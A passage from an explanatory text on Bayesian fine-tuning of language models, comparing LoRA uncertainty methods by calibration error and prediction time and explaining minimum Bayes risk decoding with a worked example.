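- Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to B and A after ordinary training.
- BLoB adapts Bayes by Backprop to LoRA and keeps its mean-field assumption.
- TFB, short for training-free Bayesianization, adds Gaussian noise to finished LoRA weights and looks for the largest amount that barely harms performance. Ou and colleagues rate its cost as medium and that of Laplace-LoRA and BLoB as high. The width of its distribution depends on how much harm the engineer tolerates, so it need not match the posterior.
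- Bayesian-LoRA generates each thin matrix from a much smaller random one, for example with 9 rows and 9 columns. Training learns the distribution of the small matrix and how to expand it.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, compared most of these methods on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, which they adapted to six sets of questions on common sense and basic knowledge. In a separate test, they adapted it to one of these sets and then tested it on computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives the average calibration error (ECE) across the six sets and across the four unfamiliar subjects, and the time per prediction relative to ordinary LoRA.

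| Method | Error, familiar questions | Error, unfamiliar subjects | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.180 | 0.355 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.173 | 0.350 | 4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.182 | About 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 0.054 | 0.343 | 1.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all LoRA weights | 0.048 | 0.172 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 0.051 | 0.192 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.050 | 0.152 | 2.8 |

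(The times for BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA are for four samples. BLoB's calibration results used ten, so they took longer than the table shows.)

Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest calibration error on only two of the six familiar sets, and on one of these it nearly tied with BLoB. On average, it was about as good as BLoB and the full version of Laplace-LoRA. Its advantages were faster prediction and better calibration on unfamiliar subjects. Training took 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA but needed almost no extra memory.

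Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, removed most of the calibration error without any random weights. On unfamiliar subjects it did slightly better than BLoB, although its results varied a lot between training runs. But it hardly helped a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights in a test on math problems. The calibration error there was 0.090 with ordinary LoRA, 0.089 with temperature scaling, 0.071 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.063 with Bayesian-LoRA.

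None of the methods was well calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. This may be partly because only the LoRA weights are random, so their distribution mainly represents uncertainty about what the model learned from the small data set. Most of the model's knowledge of law or engineering is in the original weights, which are the same in every sample. If the original weights cause a mistake, the samples may not disagree, even though their LoRA weights differ.

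### Choosing the answer most similar to the rest

For multiple-choice questions, a Bayesian language model can average the probabilities of the options. Longer texts are harder to average, because two samples almost never match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation, instead chooses the sample that is most similar to all the others. If u(y, y′) measures the similarity of two texts, it picks the text y′ with the highest

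score(y′) = sum over all samples y of u(y, y′)

If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the score is the number of votes, so self-consistency is a special case.

Suppose a model is asked five times which day a meeting is on. Three answers give Tuesday in different words, and two give Thursday in identical words. Counting exact matches selects Thursday. Another method scores each answer by adding up its similarity to all five answers, including itself. If the similarity is 1 between identical answers, 0.9 between the differently worded Tuesday answers, and 0.3 between answers with different days, each Tuesday answer scores 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.4 and each Thursday answer scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.9, so this method selects Tuesday.

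*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) combines this choice with random weights. The method uses variational inference to learn a distribution over the weights. It draws several sets of weights from this distribution, as a Bayesian network does, and generates several texts with each set. It then selects one text by agreement, like a voting network.

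They describe three ways to combine the texts, two of which work even if the model's probabilities are unavailable. One compares every text with all the others, which takes 1,600 comparisons for four sets of weights with ten texts each. The other compares each text only with those from the same weights, then adds up the scores of texts that occur more than once, which takes 400.

The third way averages the probabilities of the next piece of text over all sets of weights at each step, then samples from the average. This requires access to the probabilities and enough memory to run all the versions together. It has the same effect as choosing a version at random for each new piece of text, like using a fresh seed for each toss in the earlier coin example. The other two ways use the same weights for a whole text, like tosses that share a seed. With the third way, the pieces can fit together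 less well, although each version takes into account the text written so far.

A low winning score can also be a reason to abstain. In the example with the meeting, the winner's average similarity to the five samples is 3.4 / 5 = 0.68. If all five had been identical, it would be 1. Daheim and colleagues found that scores based on random weights were useful for deciding which inputs to leave unanswered. Random weights also improved the chosen texts and reduced made-up content, in some cases without extra computation. Using more sets of weights and more texts improved the results further.

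The improvement was larger when different weights produced more varied texts, which suggests that the method helps least when all the versions make the same mistake. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Sets of weights drawn from a single distribution have the same training data and usually differ much less than these models, so they probably share even more mistakes.
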